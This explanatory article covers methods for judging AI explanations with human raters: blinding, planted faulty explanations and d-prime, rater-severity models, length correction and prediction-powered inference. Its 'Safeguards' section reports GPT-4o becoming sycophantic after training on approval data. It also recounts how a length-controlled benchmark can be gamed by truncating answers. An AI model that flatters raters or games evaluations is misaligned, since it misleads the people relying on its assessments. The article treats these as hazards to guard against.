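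Raters also give higher marks when the AI's answer is right, so they shouldn't know whether it was. Hiding this only partly helps, because experts can often work it out. Showing two explanations of the same answer side by side also helps, because the rater's opinion of the answer then affects both. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used this layout to compare answers from different tools. Clinicians saw two answers to the same question, identically formatted and in random positions, with the makers' names hidden. The researchers discarded ratings that took less than ten seconds.

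Finally, every rater should see every method, in random order, so that a harsh rater lowers all the marks equally. In the recordings study, changes from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%. If a bank gave each new interface to a different officer, differences in the ratings could easily reflect the officers instead of the interfaces.

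### Planting wrong explanations

Researchers can test whether experts approve correct explanations more often than wrong ones by making some explanations wrong. For the refused loan, they might delete the debt, reverse the sign on savings or swap in the reasons from another applicant's file. Experts then approve or reject each explanation without knowing which ones are altered.

An approval rate of 80% for sound explanations is much less impressive if the same experts also approve 60% of the planted ones. A statistic called d-prime combines the two figures. The idea behind it is that every explanation gives the expert a stronger or weaker impression of soundness, and the expert approves when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions from sound and from wrong explanations each follow a bell curve of the same width, d-prime is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

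d-prime = z(share of sound explanations approved) − z(share of wrong explanations approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84.

| Sound explanations approved | Planted wrong ones approved | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 |
| 90% | 75% | 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |

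Experts who approve 90% of sound explanations and 75% of wrong ones are more lenient than those who approve 80% and 60%, but they are about equally good at telling the two apart. Measuring this ability takes a fair number of cases. With 50 sound explanations and 50 deliberately wrong ones, the 95% interval around a score of 0.59 runs from about 0.1 to 1.1.

A bank should calculate d-prime separately for each kind of fault. Officers would probably catch a reversed sign on savings, because they know savings lower the risk, but they could miss an omitted debt if the remaining reasons seemed sufficient. If d-prime were 1.68 for reversed signs and near zero for omissions, the bank could use officers' approval to screen out reasons with reversed signs but not to find incomplete explanations. It could also plant the same faults in a list of points and in a paragraph, to see which format makes them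 easier to spot.

Raters must not be able to recognize planted explanations by their style. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. When the lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against a detailed checklist, that document came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and the work took more than twice as long. These results are a good argument for comparisons over scores, but a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have been right 99.3% of the time.

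### Agreement overall, but not on single cases

One study with clinicians used several of these precautions. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that explains predictions about intensive-care patients through clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury. They compared it with a feature attribution, which lists single measurements. A language model turned each method's output into a short paragraph, and four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared 50 pairs of paragraphs in random order. The specialists answered the first two questions below without knowing which method each paragraph came from, and saw the underlying analyses only for the third.

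| Which paragraph ... | Concepts preferred | Attribution preferred | Tie | Agreement on single cases (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasons better in clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| is more faithful to the analysis behind it? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The counts are majority votes. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the first question, all four clinicians favoured the concepts overall, but one clinician's opinion of a particular pair barely predicted another's.

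Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to clinicians' different habits with ties. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. Yeo and colleagues also point out that when two clinicians both chose a side on the first question, they agreed 68% of the time. But the clinicians would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, given how often each favoured the concepts.

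A hospital could reasonably use such votes to choose between two methods, but not to find out which of the 50 explanations were bad. Even the overall preference may have come more from the names given to the concepts than from the method. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o repeat the first comparison after removing these names, such as "Progressive AKI", which a language model had written. The advantage disappeared, with 24 votes to 23. When they had a language model sort the attribution's measurements into concepts, the attribution won by 39 to 11. However, GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for the clinicians, since it hardly agreed with them on single cases either.

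Agreement on single cases is sometimes higher. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), it was 0.57 for one expert on a similar scale and about 0.7 for the average of two. Averaging helps when raters partly agree, but it helps little when agreement is close to zero.

### Separating the rater from the explanation

Statistical correction starts from a model of what goes into a rating:

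rating = quality of the explanation − severity of the rater + effect of agreeing with the AI + effect of length + chance

Suppose a strict officer gives interface A an average of 3.0 out of 5, and a lenient officer gives interface B 3.6. Both also rated the same 20 explanations, and the strict officer's marks on these averaged 1.0 lower. Adding half a point to the strict officer's marks and subtracting half a point from the lenient officer's gives 3.5 for A and 3.1 for B, which reverses the order. Without the 20 shared explanations, the bank couldn't tell whether the original gap came from the interfaces or the officers.

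Educational testers use a more refined version called the many-facet Rasch model. It describes the odds that an explanation gets one mark rather than the mark below:

log (chance of mark k ÷ chance of mark k − 1) = quality − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for mark k

If an explanation has a quality of 2, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the odds that a rater with a severity of 0 gives a 4 rather than a 3 are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds are even.

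Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted this model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Some of the 15 raters were consistently harsh and others lenient, and one kept mostly to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of several of the systems that wrote the summaries. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily more accurate, and confirming it would require a measure of quality other than the ratings.

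The usual models treat a rater's severity as fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) says this may be unrealistic, because severity may vary with the case and the order of rating. For example, an officer might be harsher on refusals than on approvals, or harsher late in the day.

A more serious limit is that the model can only estimate how raters differ from one another. If every officer gives low marks to any explanation that mentions savings raising the risk, none of them will look severe, and the model will mistake their shared belief for low quality in the explanations. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a faulty scale either. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026, *Rating the Raters*) analysed how nine language models rated online comments for hatefulness. On a question about violence, the language models agreed well (0.76 out of 1). Yet the steps between the five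 possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not consistently require a more violent comment.

The term for agreement also needs care, because a good explanation may have persuaded the officer to agree with the AI. Subtracting the effect of agreement would then take away some of the credit the explanation deserves. The bank should therefore record the officer's own decision before showing the explanation, and adjust for whether that first decision matched the AI's.

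### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for language models, is the best-known example of correcting for length. A GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers and picks the better one each time. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

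They fitted a regression that predicts the winner from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was for the baseline. They then set the difference in length to zero and recalculated, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with people's votes on the public site Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although those votes have biases of their own.

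Correcting for length created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving in full only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the shortened answers' failures to their length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced it to 12.2%.

The method also needs short and long answers from every model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If interface A always shows one sentence and interface B always shows a page, no regression can separate the effect of length from that of the design.

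Longer explanations may also deserve their higher marks. An explanation of the refused loan that cites both the debt and the missed payments is longer and better than one that cites only the debt. Subtracting marks for length would penalise it for being complete. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a case where this would have happened. Among answers to the same question, all six AI judges scored longer ones higher because they covered more of what the question asked for. But writers whose answers were more than twice as long overall scored no better, with averages of 0.868 and 0.875.

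Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length in their legal documents. For 300 comparisons, they replaced the weaker document with a new version that was longer than the best one. The lawyers' preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the best document in the original comparisons as much as it hurt it in the new ones, length accounts for about two thirds of the original preference above chance. But they don't call all of this bias, since a longer document may contain more useful analysis.

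A bank can avoid some of this difficulty by varying length separately from content. It could show officers the same two reasons in 30 words and in 90, and measure how much the extra words raise the rating. It should then subtract only that amount.

### A few measured decisions and many ratings

Every correction so far requires someone to name the bias first. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that doesn't. It uses a small set of accurate measurements to find out how far a large set of cheap predictions is wrong on average:

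corrected average = average prediction for all cases + average of (actual result − prediction) in the tested cases

Suppose a bank has 10,000 rated explanations from each interface. It has used older data to work out how to predict from a rating whether the officer's decision was right. A panel thoroughly investigates 100 randomly chosen files per interface and establishes whether each decision was right.

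| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions predicted from all ratings | 70% | 80% |
| Actual result minus prediction, tested files | +2 points | −12 points |
| Corrected estimate | 72% | 68% |
| 95% interval | 64% to 80% | 60% to 76% |

The ratings favoured B by 10 points, and the corrected estimates favour A by 4. The intervals come from this formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the prediction errors ÷ tested cases + variance of the predictions ÷ all cases)

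If the standard deviation is 0.42 for the prediction errors and 0.18 for the predictions, the margin of error for each interface is 1.96 × √(0.42² ÷ 100 + 0.18² ÷ 10,000), or about 8 points. The margin for the difference between the interfaces is about 12 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from 8 points in B's favour to 16 in A's, so 100 tested files are too few to show which interface is better.

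The ratings overestimated B relative to A by 14 points, with an interval of about 2 to 26 points. The bank doesn't know whether this bias came from B's length, its polish or its fit with what officers already believed, but it has learned not to choose between these interfaces by their ratings.

The ratings contributed little in this example. With the tested files alone, the margin for each interface would have been about 9 points instead of 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference, the bank would need to test about 1,800 files per interface with the ratings and about 2,050 without them. Ratings that predicted decisions better would reduce the number of files further.

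Bad ratings need not make the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight. If ratings are unrelated to decisions, the best weight is close to zero and the bank is left with the average of the tested files. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with something even simpler, using easily collected scores to organise the sample that people will check. A bank could, for example, test files with low, middling and high ratings in proportion to how often each occurs.

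The correction works only if the tested files are a random sample. Testing only the files that officers complained about would give the wrong correction for all the others. The panel's verdicts also become the standard, whatever its members believe. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) likewise treats "ground truth" in general as a definition of the target, not as an error-free measurement. The method also corrects averages, so it can't show whether the explanation of a particular refusal was good.

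### Correcting the reasons themselves

An officer who writes "the debt is missing" gives the bank a claim it can test by checking the file and running a removal test on the debt. The bank can then count confirmed faults, which are harder to distort with polished writing than an average mark is.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes explanatory interactive learning, which uses experts' corrections to train the model. The model picks a case, predicts an answer and shows which parts of the input mattered. If the answer is wrong, the expert supplies the right one. If the answer is right but the reasons are wrong, the expert marks the parts that should not have mattered. The program then makes copies of the case, changing the marked parts at random but keeping the answer the same. Training on these copies teaches the model to ignore the marked parts.

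They tested this on pictures of clothing with a small square added in one corner. The square's shade indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained normally relied on the squares and got only 48% of the test pictures right. With one corrected copy of each training picture, it got 82%. The corrections came from a program that always marked the right parts, so the result shows what perfect criticism could achieve, whereas real experts will make mistakes.

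Teso and Kersting also ran a small study of how people react to wrong reasons. They told 17 students the correct rule for classifying some simple images, then showed them a model learning the task. The students saw the same predictions three times, and the last few were always right. When the explanations came to match the rule, 65% believed that the model had learned it. With no explanations, 35% believed so, and with explanations that stayed wrong, only 12% did. Wrong reasons can therefore make people doubt a model even when its answers are right, at least if they know the right reasons for certain, which doctors and credit officers seldom do.

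That uncertainty is the main danger of the method. Readers who doubted that the word "Chicago" could signal a fake hotel review would have marked it as irrelevant, and the model would have lost a real clue. The form of the correction can also distort what an expert means. An officer who marks "savings, plus four" probably thinks that savings should lower the risk, but the program would train the model to ignore savings.

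The bank should therefore treat each correction as a hypothesis and check the retrained model on cases from a new source with known outcomes. The network that relied on the telltale squares would have looked better than the corrected one if both had been tested on more pictures with the same squares. Likewise, a hospital that trains its model to ignore the type of X-ray machine may see accuracy fall on its own patients and rise at other hospitals.

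### Safeguards

Developers should not evaluate a system with the same ratings they used to train it. Training on approval raises approval whether or not the explanations improve, as OpenAI found when thumbs-up data helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. Something similar may have happened on AlpacaEval, where the models that lost most when scores were corrected for length were open models trained on human or AI preferences. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. A bank should keep a separate group of officers and a separate set of files for evaluation. It should also replace its planted explanations from time to time, because developers who repeatedly pick the version that scores best are fitting the system to the test.

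Evaluations should report results separately for each level of expertise. Suppose junior officers approve 85% of planted wrong explanations and senior officers approve 35%. If four fifths of the raters are junior, the average is 75%, which describes neither group and hides that the senior officers' approval is useful evidence. But experience doesn't always help as expected. In Yang and colleagues' study, the advantage of comparing documents over using checklists was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

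Each update to the model or the interface requires a new test. The ratings overstated interface B by 12 points, but that figure was measured on one version of B and may be wrong for the next. Raters change too, so *Reliability of AI Agents* recommends giving part of every batch to two raters and re-estimating their severity before reporting any trend. If a language model does the rating, the paper would treat each new version as a new rater. After an update, the bank can run the planted explanations again and have its panel check a new random sample of files, even if the officers' ratings haven't changed.
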